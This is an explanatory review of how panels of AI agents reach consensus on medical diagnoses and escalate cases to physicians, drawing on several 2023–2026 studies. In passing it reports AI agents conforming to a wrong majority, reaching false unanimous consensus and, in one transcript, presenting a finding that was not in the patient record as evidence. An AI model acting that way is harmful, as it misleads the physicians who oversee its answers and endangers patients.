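# Physician-in-the-loop diagnosis with several AI agents: consensus, escalation and the settling of disagreements

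## What it means for a physician to consult a panel of AI agents

In physician-in-the-loop diagnosis with several AI agents, the agents analyze the same patient's case, compare their opinions and report to a physician, who decides on the diagnosis. Each agent is a large language model (software that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language) with a task, instructions and often a role, and its output is used by other agents or people. The agents that give opinions on a case make up its panel. The design imitates how hospital physicians ask a colleague for a second opinion and call specialists together to discuss a hard case.

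In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) ran 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through panels of AI agents. One of these cases shows the steps of a consultation in order. An 8-year-old boy had had a lump under his right nipple for 18 months, and it had grown in the last six. He had some fine pubic hair, but his testes were still prepubertal in size and his bone age matched his age. Ultrasound showed a smooth oval mass with little blood flow and none of the jagged margins or calcifications typical of aggressive cancers.

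The software first picked four specialties for the boy: paediatric endocrinology, radiology, paediatric surgery and pathology. Each specialty was only a role prompt, an instruction telling a model to answer as that specialist. In each role, a model then wrote a first opinion, an answer given before seeing any of the others. The pathology opinion included a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Uneven benign breast growth (gynaecomastia) came first, followed by a benign tumour called a fibroadenoma and then secretory carcinoma, a rare low-grade cancer that can look harmless on a scan. The opinion also listed information missing from the case description, including hormone results, and recommended taking a tissue sample.

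Three different models, each acting as the pathologist, had drafted opinions that a fourth model merged into that recommendation. According to one draft, the examination and the scan were enough to diagnose gynaecomastia without a biopsy. The fourth model chose the biopsy as the safer course and noted the disagreement in its text, which was the only way anyone later in the process would have known of it.

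The agents then go through consultation rounds, in which they read each other's reasoning, or a summary of it, and may change their answers. A moderator is an agent that summarises opinions, checks for agreement or decides when agents disagree. In the protocol of Bokov and colleagues, the moderator combines the first opinions into one report, and every role votes yes or no on it. A no vote must include a critique and a proposed change. The moderator then revises the report and the roles vote again, for up to five rounds. Consensus means agreement that meets a stated rule, which in this protocol is a yes from every role. In the boy's case, all the roles voted yes in the first round.

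Two steps remain when a physician is in the loop. The first is escalation, also called deferral, in which the system passes a case to a physician because its answer looks unreliable, for instance because the agents stayed divided. The second is the final diagnosis, which the physician makes. For the boy, that would mean weighing the panel's report against the missing hormone results and the one draft that described a biopsy as unnecessary. The experiment had neither step. When the agents still disagreed after the fifth round, the software wrote the final opinion anyway and included the unresolved disagreement. Six physicians rated the quality of a sample of the outputs but did not use them to diagnose anyone.

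The escalation rule determines which cases reach a physician. Bokov and colleagues tested eight models on 190 further cases in two report formats, for a total of 3,040 runs. The roles agreed at the first vote in 39.6% of runs and eventually in 97.8%. If only lasting disagreement triggered escalation, a physician would receive 66 runs and would not see any errors in the other 2,974.

### What second opinions and team meetings achieve among humans

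*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines a second opinion as a re-evaluation of a diagnosis or treatment by an independent doctor from the same field. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought one. The second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%; in one large programme, the second doctor clarified it in a further 17%. Second opinions changed treatment more often than diagnosis. Among patients with lung cancer, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on the treatment in 37%.

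The patients behind these figures are not typical, since people mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor found no explanation or the treatment is not working. None of the 33 studies had a control group. A changed diagnosis may still be wrong, and often nobody establishes which doctor was right.

The evidence on that last point is better for multidisciplinary team meetings (tumour boards, in cancer care), where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists discuss a patient and agree on a diagnosis or a plan. Basta, Baur and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a Benefit of Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meetings for Patients*, followed 551 patients with suspected gastrointestinal cancer through 74 meetings at a Dutch hospital and checked the teams' diagnoses against pathology or later follow-up. The teams spent about five and a half minutes on a new patient. They changed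 the referring doctor's diagnosis or staging for 21.8% of patients, and their own diagnosis was correct for 93.5%.

Other studies found effects in the same direction, though their size varies widely. A review of 16 studies by Basta, Bolle and colleagues (2017), *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies*, found that meetings changed 18.4% to 26.9% of diagnoses and 23.0% to 41.7% of treatment plans. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* lists one study of urological cancers in which the meeting changed 1.6% of plans and another in which it changed 42.7%.

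The Dutch teams agreed on a wrong diagnosis for 30 patients. Fourteen of them were diagnosed with cancer but had a benign condition. For the other 16, pathology, surgery or further imaging later established a malignant diagnosis that the team had not reached. A correct diagnosis was most strongly associated with who presented the case. Patients were 20% more likely to get one when their own treating physician presented, while the length of the meeting and the presence of a chairperson made no difference. The study was observational and the association only just reached statistical significance. It is still relevant to the design of AI panels, because an agent works from what someone has written down, whereas the treating physician had seen the patient that morning.

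Human teams also go wrong in ways that are easy to recognise in software. Drawing on 85 studies, *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that core specialists miss meetings and results arrive late. In one of these studies, surgeons took 47% of the speaking time, while nurse specialists and coordinators took between 1 and 4%. *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* reports interviews with 16 trainee doctors about bad group decisions. In every instance of groupthink they described, the trainees had gone along with the senior physician.

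One common remedy is to encourage dissent deliberately and record it. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites meta-analyses that found only a weak link between disagreement over the task and team performance. The best clinical evidence in the paper is about individual physicians, who did better on cases likely to bias their judgment when they had to weigh alternatives before settling on an answer.

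AI agents can reach a false consensus even without a senior colleague in the room. They may agree because of copying, deference or lost dissent rather than because they checked the evidence separately. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited six medical multi-agent systems in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis that a human still has to check.

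### Reviewer, member or judge

A physician can occupy three different places in this workflow, and results from one of them do not carry over to the others.

As a reviewer, the physician receives a finished answer and accepts, amends or rejects it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested this arrangement with a single agent. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then looked at the agent's suggestions, and each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. Reviewing a panel's answer is harder because the physician sees either a summary, which may omit dissent, or a very long transcript. In *Within the MDT Room* (2026), Kuai, Xu and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians, all of whom had trouble following such a transcript. They could not tell which agent had relied on which finding.

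A physician who is a member of the panel joins in while the agents are still discussing the case. Kuai and colleagues built MDTRoom, a system for doing this with rare diseases. The clinician describes the patient, corrects the summary that the software extracts and picks the specialist agents. Coloured badges then show which agents used each finding, and disagreements appear as separate cards. The clinician can send a correction to one agent without restarting the whole discussion.

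Twelve participants worked through one case with MDTRoom and another with a plain transcript. With MDTRoom, they found it easier to track how opinions changed (6.17 against 3.75 on a seven-point scale) and to correct a particular agent (5.83 against 3.67), and they reported less mental demand. Their confidence in the diagnosis barely differed. Half said the conflicts MDTRoom marked drew their attention to ambiguous findings they might otherwise have missed. The study was small and its participants were young (mean age under 27). It measured understanding, control, engagement and workload, but not whether the diagnoses were right.

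A physician who acts as a judge sees only the cases that the agents could not settle. This role saves the most time, but it gives the physician no chance to catch an error on which the agents agree. Its safety therefore depends on how well disagreement identifies wrong answers. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical exam-style questions without physicians, found that consultation made agents unanimous more often but made their unanimous answers less accurate. The paper recommends deciding whether to escalate from the votes cast before the agents interact.

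### When the "attending physician" is software

The vocabulary of this field can mislead, because an "attending physician" may be an AI agent. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes such a system, CAMP, and tests it on 2,000 hospital records. In CAMP, the attending-physician agent assembles three specialist agents, and each specialist votes to keep or refuse every candidate diagnosis, or abstains. When keep and refuse votes conflict, the system "escalates" the diagnosis to the attending-physician agent.

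In one record, the candidate diagnosis was mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialist agents voted to reject it because the record showed no signs of inflammation in the rest of the body and no abscess on imaging. The infectious disease agent voted to keep it because of local redness and swelling. The attending-physician agent correctly sided with the minority, on the grounds that the missing signs belong to a later stage of the disease. No human took part in this decision, and Lu and colleagues say that any real deployment would need physician oversight.

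AI agents often settle a panel's disagreements without a physician. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a "judge agent" picks the diagnosis if the specialist agents have no majority after the last round, so the cases that divide the panel most never reach a person. Whether a physician is in the loop therefore depends on whether a human can change the answer before it becomes final, not on whether the system's description uses the word "physician."

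### From the first panels to the present gap

Role-playing medical panels date from late 2023, when *MedAgents* (2023) had agents with specialist roles discuss exam questions until they agreed. In *MDAgents*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) assigned each question to one agent or a team, depending on its difficulty. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a panel of four "doctor" agents and a supervisor on 302 rare-disease cases. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, the panel named the right condition as most likely in 34.11% of first consultations, against 19.65% for GPT-4 alone. Much of the work from 2026 tries to fit the panel to the patient. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) argues that earlier systems copied the structure of a team meeting but not its ability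 to adapt, as when a human team calls in another specialist because an unexpected laboratory result has changed the question.

Physicians are largely missing from this line of work. Separate research gives them a single model to consult. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes two randomised trials of that kind. One found no significant gain in diagnostic reasoning, and the other found better decisions about patient management. More recently, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with one model's help.

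The two bodies of research leave a gap even when combined. A panel can be more accurate than a single model on a benchmark and still be a worse adviser if its unanimity discourages a physician from questioning a wrong answer. It could also be a better adviser if its disagreements show the physician where to look, as half the MDTRoom participants reported. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports gains from a council of models and names prospective studies with a physician in the loop as the next step.

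## How the panel is chosen and gives its first opinions

Designers build panels in three ways. The cheapest is to run one model several times with different role prompts. Other designers combine models from different developers, and a few attach a general language model to models trained for one medical task, such as reading heart tracings. A panel is worth its extra cost only if its members do not all make the same mistakes.

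### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three agents each give the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. A unanimous diagnosis is more reliable than a majority one. All three agents are wrong in only 0.8% of cases, so in the 52% of cases where they are all right or all wrong, they are right 98.5% of the time.

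Now suppose that the three agents share one judgement in half the cases, as copies of the same model might, and judge independently in the other half. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right in only 84.8% of cases. The agents agree more often than before (in 76% of cases), but their unanimous answers are less reliable, being right only 86.3% of the time. Unanimous mistakes rise from 0.8% to 10.4% of all cases. A physician who saw only the votes would probably prefer this panel because its agents agree more often.

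In the example, answers are only right or wrong, and all wrong agents count as agreeing. Real agents can name different wrong diseases, which a physician would see as disagreement, so the example overstates how often a mistaken panel looks unanimous. The overstatement is smaller if models often choose the same wrong answer.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to general multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture,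 shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Overlapping training data is a likely reason that different models make the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong and found that the two developers' models shared some confident errors. It lists shared biases from training, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible explanations. The comparison was exploratory and covered only 46 questions.

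A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separates the two things that determine how often a pair of models is wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Two agents from the panel with shared judgements each have an error rate of 0.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both are wrong in 4% + 8% = 12% of cases. Replacing one with an equally accurate but less similar model might lower the correlation to 0.4, which would reduce the rate of shared errors to 10.4%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.5 would reduce it to 5.5%.

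Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues support this. They had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and read each judgement from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore do more harm than good.

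A vote also cannot select a right answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 maths problems and found 17 that every model failed, more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Even when a member does give the right answer, the vote can miss it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

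None of these tests was medical. In diagnosis, agents can also make the same mistake because they all read the same record. The boy with the breast lump had no hormone results on file, so even agents from three developers might have agreed on the same wrong answer for that reason alone.

### Panels with models from different developers

The most direct medical test is *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared a single model, a panel of three copies of that model, and a mixed panel with one model each from OpenAI (o4-mini), Google (Gemini-2.5-Pro) and Anthropic (Claude-4.5-Sonnet). The agents had no specialist roles and all received the same instructions, so that only the choice of models differed. A supervisor agent moderated the discussion and wrote the final ranked list. No physician helped make the diagnoses, though one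 checked the scoring of the HMS cases.

The table gives the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis came first on the list. The first three sets contain rare diseases and the fourth contains complex published case reports.

| Set | Cases | Best single model | Best panel of one model | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 30.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
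| LIRICAL | 370 | 36.2% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| DiagnosisArena | 165 | 32.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The mixed panel led on three of the four sets, but some of the leads were tiny: 60 correct cases against 59 on DiagnosisArena, and a difference of two cases on MME. On LIRICAL, by far the largest set, Gemini alone did slightly better. The mixed panel's advantage is clearer when all ten of its top diagnoses are counted. Across all the rare diseases, its top ten included the correct diagnosis in 61.4% of cases, against 57.1% for the best single-model panel. This figure may be more useful to a physician who wants to know what else to consider.

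The comparison is also less clean because o4-mini supervised every panel in the main experiment, so the "single-vendor" panels of Gemini or Claude agents included a second developer's model. Yuan and colleagues tried other supervisors on the MME cases. Three copies of o4-mini put the right diagnosis first in 15% of cases when o4-mini supervised them and in 32.5% when Gemini did. Gemini alone scored 30%, so the supervisor may have done much of the diagnosing. The mixed panel still scored highest under all three supervisors, with 40% to 42.5%.

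One patient in the MME set had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. Three copies of o4-mini discussed the case without naming the correct diagnosis, a rare syndrome in which parts of the ribs are missing. In the mixed panel, the Gemini agent listed it third, and the o4-mini agent ranked it first in the next round. Mixing models from different developers should make such corrections possible, because one model may suggest a diagnosis that the others miss.

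The printed transcript also shows a weakness. The agents' opening prompt mentioned only an abnormal thorax. Gaps in the ribs first came up as a textbook feature of the syndrome, but the Gemini agent later described them as a finding in this patient, and the Claude agent called that finding "game-changing". The diagnosis was right, but a physician reading the panel's reasoning would have seen evidence that was not in the panel's input.

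These experiments were run in late 2025, and newer models now outperform the ones tested. Accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so mixing models may help less with those of late 2026.

### Whether a specialist label adds specialist knowledge

Most medical panels rely on role prompts, either alone or combined with different models. Bokov and colleagues warn against treating a role label as validated specialisation, because the label normally comes from an instruction, not from training or testing in the specialty. They also point out that a panel usually makes more model calls than the single agent it is compared with. Unless both use the same amount of computation, a gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the roles.

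On exam questions, assigning a model a medical role appears to affect its score very little. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested six models with seven descriptions of doctors, a neutral instruction and irrelevant sentences such as "This is a sentence." They report that scores with the role prompts differed from those in the other two conditions by less than two percentage points. On US licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a "medical student" and 78.2% as an "expert doctor".

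Liang and colleagues then identified the internal units in three of the models whose activity changed most under a given role, and switched them off. If a "resident" reasoned differently from the other roles, disabling its units should have reduced its accuracy more than theirs. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whichever role's units they disabled. They conclude that role prompts change the style of an answer but not the reasoning behind it. However, many of the questions tested recall, where a role can make little difference.

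Roles had a much larger effect on judgements of urgency. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. A one-sentence prompt gave the models a role, such as emergency physician or nurse. It raised accuracy by about 20 points on 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes and lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. The prompt contained no medical facts, so it probably changed how readily the models treated a case as urgent rather than what they knew about strokes. This helps in an emergency department but does harm in a family practice.

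Role prompts can give agents different leanings, which is of some use on a panel, but the evidence does not show that they give agents different knowledge. Their effect on a whole panel is also unpredictable. Lu and colleagues compared MedAgents, which uses fixed specialties, with a majority vote among agents that all had the same prompt. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system names wrong diagnoses or omits right ones. The identically prompted agents scored higher with the model Llama-3.1-70B (85.8 against 82.8), but the fixed specialists scored higher with Gemma-3-27B (85.3 against 78.2). The two methods also combine opinions differently, so roles are not the only possible cause of these differences.

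Different training or source material makes an agent more of a specialist than a role prompt alone does. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) joined GPT-4o to models trained on electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound. On a measure of how well the system separates patients with and without a condition, the score rose from 0.671 to 0.798 (0.5 is chance). In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), each analyst agent has its own role prompt and compares the patient with a different past case, and another agent reconciles their readings.

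### Fitting the panel to the case

Systems that fit the panel to the patient let an agent decide who is needed, and sometimes whether a panel is needed at all.

In MDAgents, by Kim and colleagues, a moderator agent reads the question and classifies its complexity as low, moderate or high. A low-complexity question goes to a single primary care agent. For a moderate one, a recruiter agent picks specialists who discuss it as a team. A high-complexity question passes through several teams in sequence, from initial assessment through diagnosis to a final review, and each team gives the next a written report. Answers took an average of 15 seconds for low-complexity questions, 96 seconds for moderate ones and nearly four minutes for high-complexity ones.

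With this sorting, accuracy on text questions was 81.2%. It was 64.2% when every question was treated as low complexity, 71.6% when all were treated as moderate, and 65.8% when all were treated as high, so using the largest structure for everything did worse than using a single team. The samples were small, with 50 questions from each dataset. Kim and colleagues also checked the sorting on 25 questions by solving each one ten times at every level. They estimate that the moderator picked the most successful level about 81% of the time, with wide variation between questions.

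CAMP, Lu and colleagues' system, always convenes a panel but chooses its members based on what is uncertain about the patient. Its attending-physician agent makes a provisional judgement on each candidate diagnosis and lists the organ systems involved, the ambiguous findings and the main sources of doubt. It then writes each specialist a role prompt with a specific task. For instance, it might ask a neurologist agent to focus on an artery that did not show up on a scan and the patient's wide-based gait.

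CAMP's choices of specialist look sensible. Without knowing which hospital service had treated a patient, it picked a psychiatrist in 70% of assignments for psychiatric patients and an obstetrician-gynaecologist in 50% of assignments for obstetrics and gynaecology patients. It often picked an endocrinologist for podiatry patients, whose foot disease can be caused by diabetes. Sensible choices don't necessarily improve diagnosis, however. CAMP clearly beat MedAgents, which uses fixed specialists, with two models and matched it with a third, but the two systems also settle disagreements differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the members.

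Results from both systems favor small panels. MDAgents performed best with three agents. In a test of CAMP on 200 records, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then stayed between 67.2 and 68.2 with four to seven. Lu and colleagues suggest that additional specialists mostly repeat views the panel already has. An extra vote also adds little if it repeats the others' mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

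Routing can also save time. *MedCoRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing 13 liver diseases in which a router agent checks for contradictory findings, problems in several organs or an unusual presentation. If it finds none, a generalist agent makes the diagnosis alone in about 10 seconds. Otherwise the router calls in specialist agents, and the process takes about 33 seconds. For example, jaundice with signs of kidney trouble and a rash after a new drug would bring in liver, kidney and skin specialists. They all work from the same package of clinical guidelines and known links between findings and diseases.

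The full system reached an F1 of 79.1, compared with 69.7 when a single agent handled every case. This supports using specialists, but it does not test the router, because Li and colleagues did not report a version that sent every case to the panel. Even with extra deliberation, the system recognised only 16% of liver failure cases, which were among the most complicated records in the set.

All these systems depend on an agent recognising that a case is difficult, and agents can be poor at this. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* asked agents whether they needed another specialist to help with hard medical questions. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini asked for one on 3 of 894 questions, even though they got three quarters of the answers wrong. Agents running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini asked 219 times.

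The panel did better when a separate critic agent identified a specific gap in the reasoning before the panel decided whether to recruit. On 100 exam questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 43% when the panel judged its own needs, 46% with the critic but no recruitment and 54% with both. With GPT-4o-mini on the full benchmark, adding recruitment to the critic raised the score by less than one point.

### What each agent has read before it answers

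Choosing different models makes the agents more independent, but they can lose that independence if they read each other's opinions before giving their own. CAMP's specialists judge the record separately. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the agents spoke in turn and each read the whole conversation first, so only the first speaker gave an opinion that the others hadn't influenced.

In one case, the o4-mini agent answered first and correctly put a scarring disease of the kidney at the top of its list. The Gemini agent then ranked it sixth, and the Claude agent left it out. Both had missed the disease when working alone, and reading the first list evidently did not persuade them. The o4-mini agent had dropped the disease by its next turn, and it was missing from the panel's final answer.

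Agents can also become alike by reading the same background material. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment*, looking up medical literature during the discussion and recruiting new specialists each helped when used alone. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 26.3% with the literature alone to 23.0% with both. The new specialists read the same literature summary as the other agents, which the paper suggests could cause redundant advice and correlated errors.

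Collecting first opinions separately takes little extra work and records each agent's opinion before the others could influence it. Nguyen and colleagues advise basing escalation on the votes cast before the agents interact, which is only possible in systems that collect those votes.

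## How the agents turn separate opinions into one answer

*MedAgents* set out a procedure in 2023 for combining the agents' first opinions into one answer, and later systems have kept its outline while changing the individual steps. Physicians took no part in these systems' decisions, although they rated the results in some studies.

### The basic procedure

The procedure in *MedAgents* answers multiple-choice exam questions. One of them describes a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur who coughs and has trouble breathing while feeding. It offers four possible causes, including a missing piece of chromosome 22 and exposure to lithium in the womb. The system reaches an answer in five steps:

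1. The model lists the specialties it needs, usually five for the question and two for the answer options.
2. The five question specialists analyse the case separately. The two option specialists then read these analyses and assess the options.
3. Another agent condenses all the analyses into a report.
4. Every specialist votes yes or no on the report. Those who vote no propose changes, the model revises the report, and everyone votes again, up to five times.
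5. A decision-making agent reads the question, the options and the report, and chooses an answer.

Voting gives the specialists only limited control. In the published algorithm, a voter receives the report and the name of its specialty, but not the patient's case or its own earlier analysis, so it may not notice if the report leaves out a finding. If the fifth vote fails, the model revises the report once more and passes it on without another vote. The decision-making agent then chooses the answer, and the specialists don't vote on it.

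Most of the gain in accuracy came from the separate analyses. On US licensing questions, a single model that reasoned step by step got 55% right. Adding the specialists' analyses raised this to 62%, adding the report to 65%, and adding the votes and revisions to 67%. On a sample of 300 questions, the votes and revisions added about six correct answers, a difference that chance could explain.

The full procedure also beat self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. With GPT-4, the panel averaged 86.7% across nine sets of questions, compared with 83.0% for self-consistency. But the panel usually needed at least 16 calls to the model per question, while self-consistency needed five, so the extra calls may explain the gain. The models are also three years old, and later ones have much higher baseline scores.

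A review of 40 wrong answers in *MedAgents* traced 77% of them to missing or misapplied medical knowledge. Copies of the same model are unlikely to correct such errors in each other.

### What the agents show each other

Agents can also read each other's reasoning directly instead of a shared report. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (Lee, Wang and Yang, 2025) tested this on 420 hospital progress notes, with the doctors' assessments and plans left out. Five specialist agents, all running on Llama-3-70B, gave yes-or-no answers on whether each patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. They answered separately in the first round, then read everyone's reasoning before answering in each later round.

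Agents can change their votes after seeing the others' opinions, which can correct an error or create a false consensus. One patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4 mg/dL. The nephrologist agent first voted yes to acute kidney injury, while the internal medicine agent voted no because the diagnosis requires a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50%. After reading the other agents' reasoning, the nephrologist agent correctly changed its vote. In another patient, creatinine was falling, but the cardiologist agent abandoned its correct no vote "to align with the majority opinion".

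The agents in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* also exchange the results of small experiments on the case description. An agent deletes, reverses or alters a group of findings, and the system measures how the model's confidence changes:

gap = |P(diagnosis from the original case) − P(diagnosis from the edited case)|

A large gap in confidence between the original and edited cases suggests that the model's diagnosis depends on the edited findings. But if the model switches from 90% confidence in one disease to 90% confidence in another, the gap is zero, so the system also scores how much the two diagnoses differ in meaning. In a test on 30 cases with a small Llama model, removing these experiments reduced the number of correct diagnoses from 13 to seven. The experiments can show a physician which findings influence the model, but not whether those findings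 should influence it.

Some panels include a critic. In Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, for example, one agent challenges the leading diagnosis. A critic does not reliably help. Lu and colleagues tested a method in which a critic agent challenged the first prediction. It had the highest F1 of any method with Gemma-3-27B (85.6), but with GPT-OSS-20B it did no better than a single agent (75.6 against 75.8).

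### When the discussion stops

Each system needs a rule for ending the discussion and a fallback for cases in which the agents never agree.

| System | Consensus | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAgents* | Every specialist approves the report | Five votes | The model revises the report and uses it |
| Lee and colleagues | Four of five agents give the same answer | Three rounds per team, then up to two new teams | A manager agent decides |
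| *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* | 75% of specialists name the same diagnosis | A set number of rounds | A judge agent decides |
| Bokov and colleagues | Every role approves the report | Five votes, or fewer if the moderator sees nothing to change or a report repeats | Another agent writes the opinion and includes the disagreement |

How strict a percentage threshold is depends on the size of the panel. A 75% threshold requires three specialists to agree unanimously, because two out of three is only 67%, but it allows one specialist in a panel of four to dissent. The type of question matters too. When five agents answer yes or no, only a 3–2 split falls short of 80%, so they would reach consensus in the first round 37.5% of the time even if they answered by tossing coins.

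The panels that Lee and colleagues tested agreed almost at once, averaging between 1.06 and 1.21 rounds depending on the condition, and hardly ever needed a second team. Panels that settled on a wrong answer took about as many rounds as those that settled on a right one. The discussion did not change the results much. Over 1,260 answers, the panels made 360 errors and a single agent made 366.

Consensus was less common in the counterfactual system, where agents choose between several diagnoses. With the small Llama model, the specialists reached the 75% threshold in 64% to 77% of cases, depending on the dataset. The system's average accuracy with that model was 39%, so even if every correct diagnosis came from a case with consensus, the specialists must have agreed on a wrong one in about a third of all cases.

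The judge agent decides the remaining cases, but it can choose only from a list that another agent wrote before the discussion. One patient had fluid in his lungs after a severe brain haemorrhage. At the end of the discussion, the neurosurgeon agent gave a probability of 0.996 to neurogenic pulmonary oedema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid. The radiologist agent gave 0.986 to acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The lung specialist agent had come to agree with the neurosurgeon agent, and a fourth agent answered "pulmonary edema due to central nervous system insult".

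The judge agent correctly chose neurogenic pulmonary oedema. The fourth agent had described the same condition in other words, and counting its answer as a vote for that diagnosis would have put three of the four agents in agreement, enough to meet the 75% rule. A panel can therefore appear divided only because its agents use different names for one disease, and a physician might receive a case on which enough agents already agreed.

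The system of Bokov and colleagues requires unanimity, but no agent has an absolute veto, because the moderator can end the discussion despite an objection by recording that the report needs no substantive change. This happened in 25 of the 3,040 runs. Another 41 runs ended without agreement after the fifth vote.

### Keep, refuse or neutral

In CAMP, Lu and colleagues' system, specialist agents vote on each candidate diagnosis instead of on a whole report, without consultation rounds. An agent that votes to keep or refuse a diagnosis also provides a quotation from the patient's record, a confidence score and a short explanation. An agent can also vote neutral when the evidence is insufficient or the diagnosis is outside its field, as when an addiction specialist has to assess a narrowed artery in the neck.

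The votes lead to a decision by one of three routes. If the specialists who take a side all take the same one, and they outnumber the neutral votes, their view stands. If they agree but do not outnumber the neutral votes, or if everyone is neutral, the system uses the provisional judgement that the attending-physician agent made before the specialists voted. If at least one specialist votes to keep and another to refuse, the attending-physician agent reads their arguments and decides. For the usual panel of three, the rules work out as follows:

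| Votes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Three keep, or two keep and one neutral | Accept the diagnosis |
| Three refuse, or two refuse and one neutral | Reject the diagnosis |
| Three neutral, or two neutral and one keep or refuse | Use the attending-physician agent's provisional judgement |
| Any mixture of keep and refuse | The attending-physician agent weighs the arguments |

A two-to-one majority therefore never settles a conflict, which is why a single specialist's argument could prevail in the mastitis case. The rules also give the attending-physician agent a lot of power. It chooses the specialists, provides the answer when they abstain and decides between them when they conflict. If it misreads the case, the mistake can affect all three stages.

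Lu and colleagues support the arbitration step with selected cases in which the majority was wrong, but these cases cannot show how often the attending-physician agent overrules a majority that was right. CAMP's overall results are good, but its gains over simpler methods are modest. With Llama-3.1-70B, CAMP reached an F1 of 87.5, against 85.8 for a plain majority vote. It used about 15,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per record, while the majority vote used 6,300. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, CAMP scored 91.3 and a single agent 90.0. The share of records with exactly the right set of diagnoses rose from 74.65% to 75.65%, a gain of 20 records out of 2,000.

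The task was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because the agents picked from a list of correct and incorrect diagnoses and did not have to come up with any themselves.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

A vote records only whether an agent supports a diagnosis. When agents rank several diagnoses, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how similar their rankings are. It runs from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for identical rankings:

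W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of agents and n is the number of diagnoses. Each diagnosis has a rank total, which is the sum of the ranks the agents gave it. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average.

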